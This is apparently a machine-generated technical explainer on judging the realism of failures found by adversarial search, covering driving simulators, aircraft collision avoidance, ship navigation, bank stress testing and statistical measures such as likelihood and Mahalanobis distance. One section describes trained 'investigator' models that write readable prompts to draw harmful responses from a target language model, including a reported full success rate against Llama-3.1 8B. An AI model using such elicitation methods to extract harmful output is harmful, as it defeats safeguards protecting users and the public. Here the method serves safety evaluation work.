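# Measuring the realism of adversarially generated failure scenarios

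## What it means for a generated failure scenario to be realistic

Adversarial search is an automated search for conditions that make a system fail as badly as possible. Developers of driving software use it to find crashes before the cars reach the road, and banks use a similar method to find the recession that would cost them most. A computer can try hundreds of situations in an evening, including many that a test driver would not meet in a lifetime. Some of the failures it finds could hardly occur, so someone has to decide which ones to act on. A realism measure is any procedure that grades how credible such a failure is, whether by formula, model or human judgement.

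### The parts of the search

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines a search problem by four parts: a system under test, a search domain, a fitness function and an oracle. In the paper, the system under test is software that keeps a car in its lane. The search domain is the set of conditions the searcher may set and the range of each, such as the length and bends of a road. The fitness function scores each run, in this case by how far the car strays from the centre line, and the oracle turns the score into a pass or a fail. Each run takes place in a simulator, a program that plays out the chosen conditions and lets the system respond. A scenario is one full specification of conditions, inputs and events, and a severity score measures the size of the harm.

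*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-braking test with three numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. Its search program samples 20 such scenarios, runs them, favours the most dangerous, combines and slightly changes their numbers to make new ones, and repeats the process for three hours. Other searches build a scenario step by step. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a learning algorithm picks what the environment does at each step, and the simulator returns the likelihood of that action and whether a failure has occurred. The reward uses both because adaptive stress testing, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents it, looks for the most likely path to a failure rather than the worst failure.

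In a hypothetical example, two AI purchasing agents order hospital supplies from the same supplier without a human buyer. The searcher controls two conditions, a surge in demand and a delay in deliveries, each measured in standard deviations from normal. They have a correlation of 0.8 because an epidemic that fills the hospitals also depletes the supplier's stock and keeps its drivers at home. When demand is 2 standard deviations above normal, the expected delay is therefore about 1.6 standard deviations above normal. The agents are the system under test, the simulator provides the warehouse, lorries and calendar, and the harm is the number of unmet orders.

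### Where a severity-only search ends up

*SPHINX* (2026) writes the search for a bad scenario as

$$\xi^* \in \arg\max_{\xi \in \Xi} L(\theta;\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a scenario, $L$ the loss in that scenario, $\theta$ the settings of the system under test and $\Xi$ the set of scenarios that the search may visit. The loss need not contain any term for credibility. If it has none, whatever realism the answer has must come from $\Xi$, which in driving has to respect physics, the logic of traffic and what the simulator can execute.

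Suppose the hospital searcher skips that work and only caps both conditions at 40 standard deviations. More demand and longer delays leave more orders unmet, so the search climbs to the cap and stays there. Demand at that level defeats any buyer, so the result reflects the cap and provides no information about the agents. Similar problems occur in driving research. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that aggressive searches for collisions can return a vehicle that spins in place, or one that makes a kinematically impossible turn to hit the car under test.

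The score can also rise because the simulator is wrong. If the hospital program counts an order twice whenever an agent cancels and re-places it, the search will end in scenarios full of cancellations that harm no patient. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that adversarial search can exploit simulator weaknesses in this way. Collision detectors may also have bugs, and *ICSFuzz* (2024) is devoted to finding them in driving simulators.

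Sorokin and colleagues' *SimFusion* gives evidence of how many found failures are artefacts of this kind. They ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. The detailed simulator reproduced only 6.5% of the simplified one's failures for one driving system and 9.3% for another. These figures need some caution, because the paper describes missed failures as more common than spurious ones, while its precision and recall figures imply the reverse. A separate result is easier to interpret. Six searches in the simplified simulator, each of about 600 tests in which another car cuts in, found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, while searches of about 320 tests in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures each.

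In an example from the 2025 paper, the same lane-keeping software drove the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Of the failures that Sorokin and colleagues found with a single simulator, 47% held up across simulators, compared with 70% when the search scored every road in more than one simulator at once. Even a failure that holds up across simulators may not occur on a real road, because the simulators can share a wrong assumption, such as one about tyres.

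### Six things people mean by "realistic"

Someone who calls a scenario unrealistic may have any of six complaints, and the remedy differs for each.

A scenario is **feasible** if it is compatible with physical, technical and institutional limits. Feasibility is binary. Nie and colleagues, for example, treat a trajectory through a building as invalid rather than less desirable. A scenario in which a delivery arrives before anyone orders it is also infeasible.

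**Probability** is how often a scenario would occur under ordinary conditions. Formulas exist for likelihood and for distance from what people have observed. A flood in the supplier's warehouse during the worst week of a flu season is feasible but very improbable, though such coincidences do happen.

**Plausibility** is how seriously people should take a scenario as something that could happen. A feasible scenario can be implausible. It is physically possible for two hundred ward clerks to make the same typing error on the same morning, but nobody should plan for it. Plausibility can also differ from modelled probability. A model fitted to old records full of delays at one port will give such delays a high probability even after the supplier has stopped using the port. Conversely, suppose two agents each treat the other's large order as a sign of shortage and order more in response, hundreds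 of times an hour. A model fitted to past purchasing would give this spiral a probability near zero because nothing like it is on record, but the mechanism is easy to follow and a careful hospital manager would worry about it.

**Naturalness** is how closely the behaviour in a scenario resembles behaviour seen in practice. The ordering spiral is plausible without being natural. A scenario can also be probable under a model without being natural. For example, a model that draws each hour's order independently gives a fair probability to a jagged sequence that no buyer would produce. A scenario can be natural but not feasible if its purchasing log reads normally but a lorry makes a nine-hour trip in two hours.

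Generated video often looks real without obeying physics. No model that *Principia* (2026) tests scores above 0.42 on its physics benchmark, although scores on standard visual benchmarks are around 0.8. The two scales are not directly comparable. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) avoids this problem by ranking eight models on both qualities, and finds no statistically significant correlation between them. Eight models are too few to rule out a link, but looking real is clearly poor evidence that a scenario is physically feasible.

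**Avoidability** is whether a competent system in the same scenario would have escaped the failure. For example, a national shortage of one drug that recurs every winter is feasible, probable and plausible, and both agents may behave naturally throughout, but no purchasing policy could fill the orders. *SaFeR* (2026) handles avoidability separately from its model of realistic driving, with a constraint that keeps scenarios "theoretically solvable" and excludes inevitable collisions.

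**Fidelity** is how accurately the simulator reproduces the world, so it is a property of the simulator and not of the scenario. An everyday surge with an everyday delay, met by normal buyers who could have coped, has all five of the other qualities. But if the simulator records every late delivery as lost, the resulting shortage is still fictitious. Conversely, an excellent simulator will accurately compute the effects of even an implausible surge of forty standard deviations. Low fidelity can be hard to spot. Rahmani and colleagues note that learned simulators can produce visually convincing sequences that respond wrongly once the car under test departs from the recorded drive.

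### One scenario against a whole set

These complaints concern a single scenario, but many published realism scores apply to a whole generated set. One example is the score used in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the benchmark's evaluator takes 32 simulated continuations of a traffic scene, builds a distribution from them and computes how likely the recorded future is under that distribution. The 32 continuations get one score together and no individual scores.

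A set of generated scenarios can match the data's summary statistics even when the worst failure in it is impossible. Suppose the hospitals run out of beds at a surge of 4, so demand cannot go higher. Take 1,000 generated weeks, of which 999 follow the real pattern exactly and one has both surge and delay at 5. That impossible week moves the average surge by 0.005, the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.01, and the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.805, so the set still matches the data on these measures. But an adversarial search would return that week, because it has the most unmet orders.

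Scores computed over a whole dataset can miss much larger faults. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) deliberately corrupted one component of a simulated medical dataset at a time, such as by putting every patient in the same treatment group. The standard scores did not identify the damage, and even the most sensitive of them understated it. These cases were extreme by design, but adversarial search is also designed to produce extreme cases. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) requires any metric to be able to show whether an individual sample is of low quality.

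Grading scenarios one at a time can also miss problems with the set as a whole. A thousand copies of one credible flu week would each pass, but together they would make a useless test. *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (2026) notes that a generator may produce individually plausible samples and still fail to represent the wider data. Failure searches look for rare states, and the same review cautions that a good match at the level of the set mainly tests resemblance to the available data and does not show that rare states are adequately covered.

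### The two errors and who pays for them

A realism measure can reject a failure that could happen, or admit one that could not.

Suppose a reviewer rejects the ordering spiral because it has no precedent, and it then occurs. Patients would be harmed, and so would the hospitals, which held less in reserve because the test result was clean. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) uses the phrase "illusion of safety" for what follows when a stress test misses harmful but plausible scenarios.

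Accepting the impossible week as realistic leads people to fix a problem that cannot occur. The hospitals buy reserve stock for more patients than their beds can hold, or the developer retrains the agents to hoard, which leaves everyone else short of supplies. Nie and colleagues see a similar danger in driving, where exposure to extremely unlikely behaviour can make a driving policy too cautious. Breuer and colleagues write that management "faces an embarrassing decision" about whether to react to alarming results from a highly implausible scenario. An earlier paper by the same group, *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2008), adds that such scenarios put the credibility of the whole analysis at risk. Patients eventually suffer too, because managers who have dismissed several absurd warnings are likely to dismiss a sound one.

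In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues consider a missed failure more critical than a spurious one, which wastes search effort. That ranking suits their situation because they can re-run any suspicious scenario in the detailed simulator within minutes. The hospitals have no second simulator, so people have to argue over every false alarm. A stricter measure cannot fix both errors. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that optimising only for adversarial aims can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism constraints can weaken the search.

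### "Severe but plausible"

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, asks in *Stress testing* (2026) for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible", a standard phrase among bank supervisors. Severe means harsh and varied enough to give a meaningful test of a bank's resilience. For plausibility, the Committee asks that the key variables in a scenario be consistent with one another and that a narrative explain how the scenario captures the risks, but it gives no numerical criterion.

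In the hospital case, a surge of 2 standard deviations is unremarkable, and so is a week in which deliveries run 2 standard deviations early, but the combination is inconsistent with the correlation of 0.8. Breuer and colleagues count a joint move as more plausible when it agrees with the correlations than when it goes against them. They also turn the supervisors' phrase into a procedure by setting a minimum plausibility and then searching for the greatest loss among all the scenarios that meet it. The phrase itself doesn't specify what that minimum should be.

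It also leaves open what plausibility is. *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017), a poster from Germany's central bank, equates it with a non-negligible probability of happening. The Basel Committee is looser, accepting that scenarios without any basis in historical events may be warranted where new vulnerabilities have appeared or where the data contain no severe crisis. The difference is large for purchasing agents with a short history. Mokinski's definition requires a probability for the ordering spiral before it can be called plausible, while under the Committee's approach a well-argued mechanism could be enough to include it in the test.

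The banking standard does not consider whether a loss was avoidable, because a bank has to survive a recession even if better managers would have escaped the loss. United Nations Regulation 157, by contrast, forbids automated lane-keeping systems to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as quoted in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). Its test of what is preventable uses the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates foreseeability and preventability separately. A hospital group needs the banking standard to decide how much reserve stock to hold, and the vehicle standard to determine whether the agents were at fault.

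## Likelihood under a model of ordinary conditions

Judging whether a scenario is improbable requires a baseline model, which is a probability model of ordinary conditions. Analysts fit it to data, or experts build it by hand. For the two hospital purchasing agents, it could be two bell curves, one for demand and one for delivery delay, with the earlier correlation of 0.8. The model gives every possible week a density, which is its probability per unit of demand and delay.

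Densities get very small, so people usually compare their natural logarithms. One log unit is a factor of about 2.7. A week with demand 2 standard deviations above normal and deliveries 1.6 standard deviations late is 2 log units below the most ordinary week. If deliveries are instead 2 standard deviations early, the week is 20 log units below the most ordinary one, which makes it about 66 million times less likely than the week with late deliveries. Without the correlation, the likelihoods of the two weeks would differ by a factor of only about two.

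### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing takes its likelihoods from such a model. At each step $t$ the searcher picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and the model supplies its density in the current state $s_t$. If a run ends at step $T$, the search for the likeliest failure in *Adaptive Stress Testing* amounts to

$$\text{maximise}\;\; p(x_0 \mid s_0)\, p(x_1 \mid s_1) \cdots p(x_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1}) \quad \text{over runs with } s_T \in E$$

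where $E$ is the set of failure states. A learning algorithm adds up rewards and does not multiply them, so the method works with logarithms. Every ordinary step earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$. A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus, and a run that ends safely pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example how far apart two aircraft stayed. The sum of the logs is the log of the product, so among failing runs the highest total belongs to the likeliest one.

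The bonus for causing a failure has to be large. Otherwise the searcher would score best by choosing the most ordinary disturbance at every step and letting the aircraft pass safely. Once the searcher finds a failure, it can raise its score only by finding a more likely one, so a near miss that just meets the definition of failure scores as well as an equally likely head-on crash.

The method also assumes that disturbances are independent from step to step once the state is known, so the state must include anything that persists. Suppose hospital demand stays 2 standard deviations above normal for three weeks. If the model draws each week's demand independently, this path is 6 log units less likely than the most likely path. If the model includes a week-to-week correlation of 0.9, the gap is only 2.2. Epidemics last for weeks, so a model without this correlation would make an ordinary epidemic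 look far less likely than it is.

### The aircraft study

The main test case was ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The researchers received prototypes as software whose internal state they could not see, so they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The baseline model came from radar records of the whole national airspace and described how pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow.

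A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found one from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Plain random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

In several of the failures, the aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the one told to climb starts its climb from below the other. In other cases, a pilot first moves against the instruction and then obeys it. With three aircraft, the search found encounters in which every aircraft receives conflicting messages about who should climb, and all three end up flying at the same vertical rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real defects.

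The densities are harder to use. A second version of the method runs two simulators side by side and looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor, TCAS, does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 such encounters. The three that *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes in detail have densities of $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$, $4.3 \times 10^{-11}$ and $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, a spread of fifteen orders of magnitude. Yet the researchers judged all 28 operationally rare, so the density did not track their judgment.

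Some of the mismatch arises because the density covers the pilots' moves but not the starting position, which the simulator draws beforehand and holds fixed. For the path with the middle density, the researchers were unsure how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The simulator also had no early traffic alerts, which in real cockpits make pilots careful well before the first instruction. Sudden dives towards another aircraft are therefore even rarer than the baseline model implies.

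### A 2026 application to ships

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to collision avoidance at sea. A learning algorithm steers two ships, choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each, to make a third ship collide with one of them. It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. The system under test, the third ship's collision-avoidance system, was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time.

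Here the likelihood term is a bell curve over the change from one course angle to the next, centred on zero and cut off at both ends. It favours small changes of course, so it is more a smoothness penalty than an estimate of how often real ships turn, and it barely penalises a ship that steers smoothly into another vessel. A separate term rewards ships for heading towards an interception, so the highest-scoring path need not be the most likely collision even under the bell curve.

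The failures were also specific to the system the searcher had trained against. When Sitorus and colleagues altered the system so that it dodged to port instead of starboard, the same trained searcher produced collisions in only 19 of 100 situations. Further training on both versions raised the figure to 55. A fall in the number of failures found therefore doesn't show that a system has become safer unless the searcher has been retrained.

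### Baseline models learned from data

A bell curve over course changes is easy to inspect, but it cannot describe how drivers respond to a junction or to each other. Researchers therefore train neural networks on recorded traffic and use them as the baseline for driving.

STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues presented in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), starts from a real traffic scene. Its network compresses each vehicle's future motion into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and can turn the list back into a path. The search adjusts these lists until another vehicle hits the car under test, with a penalty that grows as the lists become less probable under the distribution the network has learned. STRIVE separately checks whether the car could have avoided the collision. Because their paths come only from the network,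 the vehicles tend to keep to lanes and plausible speeds. But the penalty depends on the probability of the list, not the path, so a very probable list can still produce an odd manoeuvre where the network maps a small range of lists to many different paths.

Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, change the weights of the network itself, so that their method works with any driving model that predicts a path. Near the trained weights $\theta^\star$ they approximate the training loss as

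$$\ell(\theta) \approx \ell(\theta^\star) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The search may not move in the directions where the loss rises fastest, and it may not go further than a chosen radius. Within those limits it looks for weights that make one vehicle hit another. In one result, a car takes a right turn far too wide and runs into traffic waiting in the oncoming lane, which is an error that real drivers make.

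This protects the network's overall fit to its training data, but a network can fit thousands of recorded drives well on average and still behave absurdly in the one scene being searched for a crash. Dyro and colleagues acknowledge that they are replacing realism, a more subjective notion, with a measure they call "data-alignment", though someone still has to choose the radius.

### Prompts and their probability

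When the system under test is a language model, the scenario is often a prompt, and a language model can also serve as the baseline. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an "investigator", a language model that writes prompts meant to bring out a chosen response $y$ from a target model. They score the investigator by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

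where $x$ is the prompt, $p_m$ the target model and $p_\theta$ the investigator. The expectation rewards prompts that make the response likely. $H(p_\theta)$ rewards variety. The last term is a penalty that grows when the target model itself finds the prompts improbable as text, and the two $\beta$s set the weights. An earlier method that lacks such a penalty often returns gibberish.

On a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the investigators got Llama-3.1 8B, an old and small model, to give the harmful response every time. The prompts were readable, but readable prompts can still be artificial. For example, some training runs settled on asking the target model to repeat the wanted sentence. Such a prompt is fluent English and works well, but it reveals little about what the model would write without being asked to.

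The probability of a prompt also falls with its length. If each word has an average probability of 1 in 20, a 20-word prompt has a log-probability of about −60 and a 40-word prompt about −120, although neither is stranger than the other. Averaging the log-probability over the words removes this effect, but it can hide a short stretch of gibberish in a long prompt. Adding 10 words of gibberish at −12 each to 190 ordinary words at −2.5 each lowers the average only from −2.5 to about −3, and a prompt of slightly unusual English could easily score the same.

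A general language model can also be the wrong baseline for a deployed assistant, because its probabilities reflect the text it learned from rather than what the assistant's users ordinarily type. For example, a hospital purchasing agent might receive a stock list full of part numbers every morning, but a general language model would assign that list a very low probability.

### Density changes with the scale

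Even with a perfect baseline model, the choice of scale can reverse which of two outcomes has the higher density. Suppose the natural logarithm of the delivery delay is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the median delay is 4 days. If the analyst measures delay in days, a delay of 1.5 days has about 1.65 times the density of a delay of 4 days. If she measures the logarithm of the same delays, 4 days has about 1.62 times the density of 1.5 days.

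A change of units, say from feet to metres, doesn't affect the ranking of paths of equal length, because it multiplies all their densities by the same constant. But adaptive stress testing ends a run as soon as the failure occurs, so path lengths vary. The aircraft collisions occurred after 36 to 50 seconds. Suppose one failure takes 36 steps and another takes 50, and every disturbance in both sits at the centre of a standard bell curve. Each step then adds −0.92 to the log density, so the shorter path's total is about 13 higher. With a unit ten times as large, the standard deviation becomes 0.1, each step adds +1.38, and the longer path's total is about 19 higher.

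The probability of a range of outcomes, such as the chance that a delay exceeds ten days, is the same on any scale. The ratio of two models' densities at the same point is also unaffected, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

### The most likely path is not a typical one

If demand over 100 days varies as independent standard normal noise, the path with the highest density has demand exactly at its average every day, with a log density of about −92. On a typical path, the squares of the daily values add up to roughly 100, which lowers the log density by about 50, to −142. The flat path therefore has a density about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as high as a typical one. Yet the chance that demand stays within a tenth of a standard deviation of its average on all 100 days is about 1 in $10^{110}$. Nearly all the probability lies with irregular paths because there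 are so many more of them.

The most likely failure can look unlike a typical one. Suppose the hospitals run out of stock when the daily surges add up to 30 over the 100 days, which has a probability of about 1 in 740. The most likely failing path has a surge of exactly 0.3 every day, whereas in real shortages the surges would vary widely from day to day and average about 0.3. The flat path correctly identifies the cause as a small, sustained surge, but a manager would not see that flat pattern in the order book.

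Requiring a typical density instead of a high one, so that a path passes if its log density is near −142, rejects the flat path but accepts other unrealistic ones. If 99 days are exactly average and one day has a surge of 10, the squares again add up to 100 and the log density is exactly typical, even though a surge of 10 on a given day has a probability below 1 in $10^{23}$.

The same problem has also appeared with images. In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house number photographs are smoother and less varied, somewhat like the flat path.

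Later work moved away from the raw likelihood. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed tests of typicality, and Ren, Liu and colleagues suggested in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* dividing the likelihood by that of a second model that captures only background patterns. In 2021, Le Lan and Dinh argued in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better model would not remove the difficulty, because a change of scale can raise or lower the density arbitrarily. So the earlier result does not justify dismissing every likelihood score, but a developer who uses the raw density of a learned traffic model should first check how it scores scenes that are dull or obviously wrong.

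### One path against a whole region

According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, one benefit of finding the most likely failure is that its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. This bound applies to each failure individually, so the combined probability of the other failures can be much higher. For example, if the most likely failing path has a probability of 1 in a million and 100,000 other failing paths each have a probability of 1 in 10 million, the others have a combined probability of 1 in 100.

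Ranking defects by density can also put the rarer one first. Suppose one bug in the purchasing software causes failures only when the demand surge is between 0.500 and 0.501 standard deviations, and another causes them whenever the surge exceeds 2. The density is 0.35 in the narrow bug's range and at most 0.054 in the broad bug's, so a search for the most likely failure returns the narrow bug. But the broad bug causes failures about 65 times as often, so a hospital that can fix only one of them before winter should not use density to choose.

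The total probability of failure is separate from the likelihood of any single failure path, and engineers usually estimate it by running very many ordinary simulations. In laboratory tests over almost 6 million simulated encounters, the estimated chance of a near mid-air collision was $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ per encounter for ACAS X and $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for TCAS. A single path could not support this comparison of the two systems.

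For language models there is a cheaper route, which starts from the objective of Li and colleagues. When both weights equal 1, it matches a standard method for approximating a probability distribution, and a well-known inequality then applies:

$$\log P(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log q(x)\big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a prompt under ordinary conditions, $q$ is the investigator's distribution over prompts, and $P(y)$ is how often the response occurs when prompts come from $p$. The right-hand side is a lower limit on the failure rate. In 2025 Transluce, a research organisation to which four of the paper's authors belong, called this kind of lower limit a "propensity bound".

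The variety term matters because a weakness that many different wordings expose raises the lower bound on the failure rate far more than a single jailbreak does. A single prompt with a probability of 1 in a trillion that succeeds nine times out of ten guarantees a failure rate of at least $9 \times 10^{-13}$. If the investigator samples evenly from a million such prompts, the bound rises to $9 \times 10^{-7}$. The bound can still be far below the true rate when the investigator has missed most of the dangerous prompts, so a low value doesn't show that the model is safe. The bound also describes real use only if $p(x)$ resembles what users write.

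### Faults that several agents share

Suppose five purchasing agents serve five hospitals, and each fails on 1 day in 100. If they fail independently, the probability that all five fail on a given day is 1 in 10 billion. If a shared fault, such as a bad update to the language model that all five run on, also disables all of them on 1 day in 1,000, that probability rises to about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times higher.

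An analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the agents' individual records, because each agent can fail on 1 day in 100 in both. The correlation between any two agents is only about 0.10, which an analyst might well treat as zero. A likelihood-based search that multiplies five separate probabilities would give the joint failure a log probability of −23, when the correct value is about −7, and would move on to other scenarios.

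The baseline model therefore needs a separate variable for the shared fault. A simulator would first draw whether the model the agents share is faulty that day, then draw each agent's behaviour given that result. Someone has to think of the common cause before it can be included, and listing what the agents have in common (the underlying model, the supplier's data feed, the clock) is a better start than collecting a larger sample of days on which nothing went wrong.

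### Plausible as a likely route to a large loss

These difficulties all affect the far tail of the distribution, where there are few data. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) proposes a definition of plausibility for that region. Like reverse stress testing, it starts from the loss and works back to the most probable ways it could arise under ordinary conditions. A scenario is plausible if it is close to one of these.

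To compare different risks, Deo replaces each value with its rarity, $\Lambda_i(t) = -\log P(\xi_i > t)$, where $\xi_i$ is the $i$-th risk factor. A demand level that the hospitals exceed once in 1,000 weeks becomes 6.9, as does an equally rare delay. A function $\varphi^\star$ then measures, on a log scale, how improbable each combination of rarities is. The most likely routes are the least improbable combinations that produce a loss of the required size. Deo proves that as the required loss grows, the probability that a loss of that size arises anywhere else shrinks exponentially. The result therefore describes where probability is concentrated rather than the density at a single point.

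The shape of the tails determines whether a typical disaster combines a surge with a delay or comes from one extreme shock. Suppose that surge and delay are independent, that harm depends on their sum, and that the negative log-probability of a large value $x$ grows as $x^{1.2}$. Two shocks of half the size then have a combined negative log-probability 0.87 times that of one big shock, so the typical disaster combines both. If the exponent is 0.9, the ratio is 1.07, and the typical disaster is a single enormous surge or delay. A planner who prepares for the wrong kind of disaster would hold the wrong reserves.

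The result needs two assumptions. The first is about the tails: a combination's rarity must grow in proportion when the rarities of all its factors grow together, and each risk factor must have a fairly light tail. The normal distribution and many others have light enough tails, but power laws, which actuaries often fit to catastrophe losses, do not. The second is that doubling a very large shock multiplies the loss by about two, or by some fixed power of two. This fails for a hospital whose demand is capped at its number of beds, and for a self-reinforcing spiral of orders.

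Deo also gives a method for making scenarios from observed data. It stretches each observation by multiplying the largest factor by a number $s$ and the smaller factors by less. With $s = 2$, a week with values 7 and 1 becomes one with 14 and about 1.26. The method then keeps only the stretched weeks whose loss exceeds the target. Stretching preserves the most likely routes to such a loss and makes them far more common in the sample. With tails of exponent 1.2 and $s$ near 1.8, a loss that ordinarily occurs once in a million draws occurs about once in a thousand, at least in the limit of very large losses.

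Both of his experiments use simulated data, so the results can be compared with the true distribution. The first simulates a reinsurance market in which 30 firms share the losses on 10 insured objects. Given between 250 and 1,000 observations, the generator accurately reproduced the largest 0.1% of losses. A second generator used the correct loss distribution for each object but linked the objects with a Gaussian copula, which gives them the dependence of a multivariate normal distribution. It produced no losses of that size in 100,000 samples, whereas the true model would have produced about 100.

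The second experiment models a network of 30 banks that face 20 sources of loss and owe each other money, so one bank's default can bring down others. Deo tested networks with a single hub, with a dense core, and with links between every pair of banks. His method came closest to the true distribution in all three at the 1-in-100 level. In the fully connected network, it also reproduced the number of banks in distress and the concentration of losses at the 1-in-1,000 level.

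The Gaussian copula described each object's own behaviour correctly but got the joint tail wrong. Under a Gaussian copula, extreme values tend to become less dependent as they become more extreme, while in the simulated market they occur together. For the five purchasing agents, a Gaussian copula that matches each agent's failure rate and the correlation of 0.10 puts the probability of joint failure at roughly 1 in 20,000, which is about twenty times too low.

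Deo's definition takes its most likely routes from the baseline model's tail, so if that tail is wrong, the routes will be wrong too, and scenarios near them will pass as plausible. The data-driven recipe avoids fitting the dependence by hand, but it can only stretch what is in the record. A factor that is zero in every observation stays zero however large $s$ is, so if the supplier's port has never closed, the recipe cannot generate a scenario in which it does. The experiments also do not test the method on a real crisis, because their data come from a model whose tails were regular by construction.

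## Distance from observed conditions

Deo's method stretches the record of past conditions. A simpler use of the same record is to measure how far a scenario lies from it. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of "so many standard deviations from the average" to several quantities at once. Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues (2019), in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios*, define its square as

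$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

where $x$ is the scenario, $\mu$ the average of past conditions and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. For the hospitals, with surge $x_1$ and delay $x_2$ in standard deviations and a correlation of $r$, the formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2r\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-r^2}$$

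With a correlation of $r = 0.8$ between surge and delay, a week with both 3 standard deviations above their means has a squared distance of 10. If delay is instead 3 standard deviations below its mean, the squared distance is 90. The difference comes entirely from the correlation, since each variable is equally far from its mean in both weeks. If the correlation were zero, both squared distances would be 18, and the analyst could not use them to rank the two weeks.

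Under a normal model, a week's log density is lower than that of the most ordinary week by half the squared distance, so the farther out a week is, the lower its density. The distance also converts easily into a probability. With two quantities, the chance that a week lies at least a distance $D$ from the most ordinary week, in any direction, is $e^{-D^2/2}$. This is about 0.7% for the week with late deliveries and 3 in $10^{20}$ for the week with early ones.

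The second figure depends almost entirely on the normal distribution's thin tails. Under a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, and with the same standard deviations and correlation, the chances are 1 in 36 and about 1 in 2,100. The ranking stays the same, but the stranger week becomes more than $10^{16}$ times as likely. Traccucci and colleagues, who work in fund management, consider such fat-tailed distributions typically a better fit to market history, so a distance is safer to quote than a probability derived from it.

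As with density, taking logarithms can reverse a ranking by distance, although changing units cannot. The delays in the earlier example have a median of 4 days, and their logarithms are normally distributed. The mean delay is about 6.6 days and the standard deviation is about 8.6 days. Measured in days, a 5-hour delay is 0.7 standard deviations below the mean and a 30-day delay is 2.7 above it. Measured in logarithms, the 5-hour delay is 3 standard deviations below the mean and the 30-day delay is 2 above it.

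### The plausible region

Breuer and colleagues search for the worst plausible loss inside a region that they define from the distribution of the risk factors. With the Mahalanobis distance, the region is an ellipse for two factors and an ellipsoid for more. Suppose unmet orders grow with the sum of surge and delay, and the squared distance is limited to 10. The worst week in the region then has both factors at +3. Separate caps of 3 on each factor would also allow that week, but they would allow the week with a surge and early deliveries too.

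Adding factors can make the worst case more extreme, even when those factors are irrelevant. Under a normal model, the squared distance of an ordinary week follows a chi-square distribution, whose average equals the number of factors. Suppose the hospital group wants its region to hold 95% of ordinary weeks. With surge and delay alone, the limit on the squared distance is 6.0 and the largest surge inside the region is 2.4 standard deviations. Adding 48 irrelevant factors, such as the price of copper, raises the limit to 67.5 and the largest surge to 8.2 standard deviations, although nothing about the hospitals has changed.

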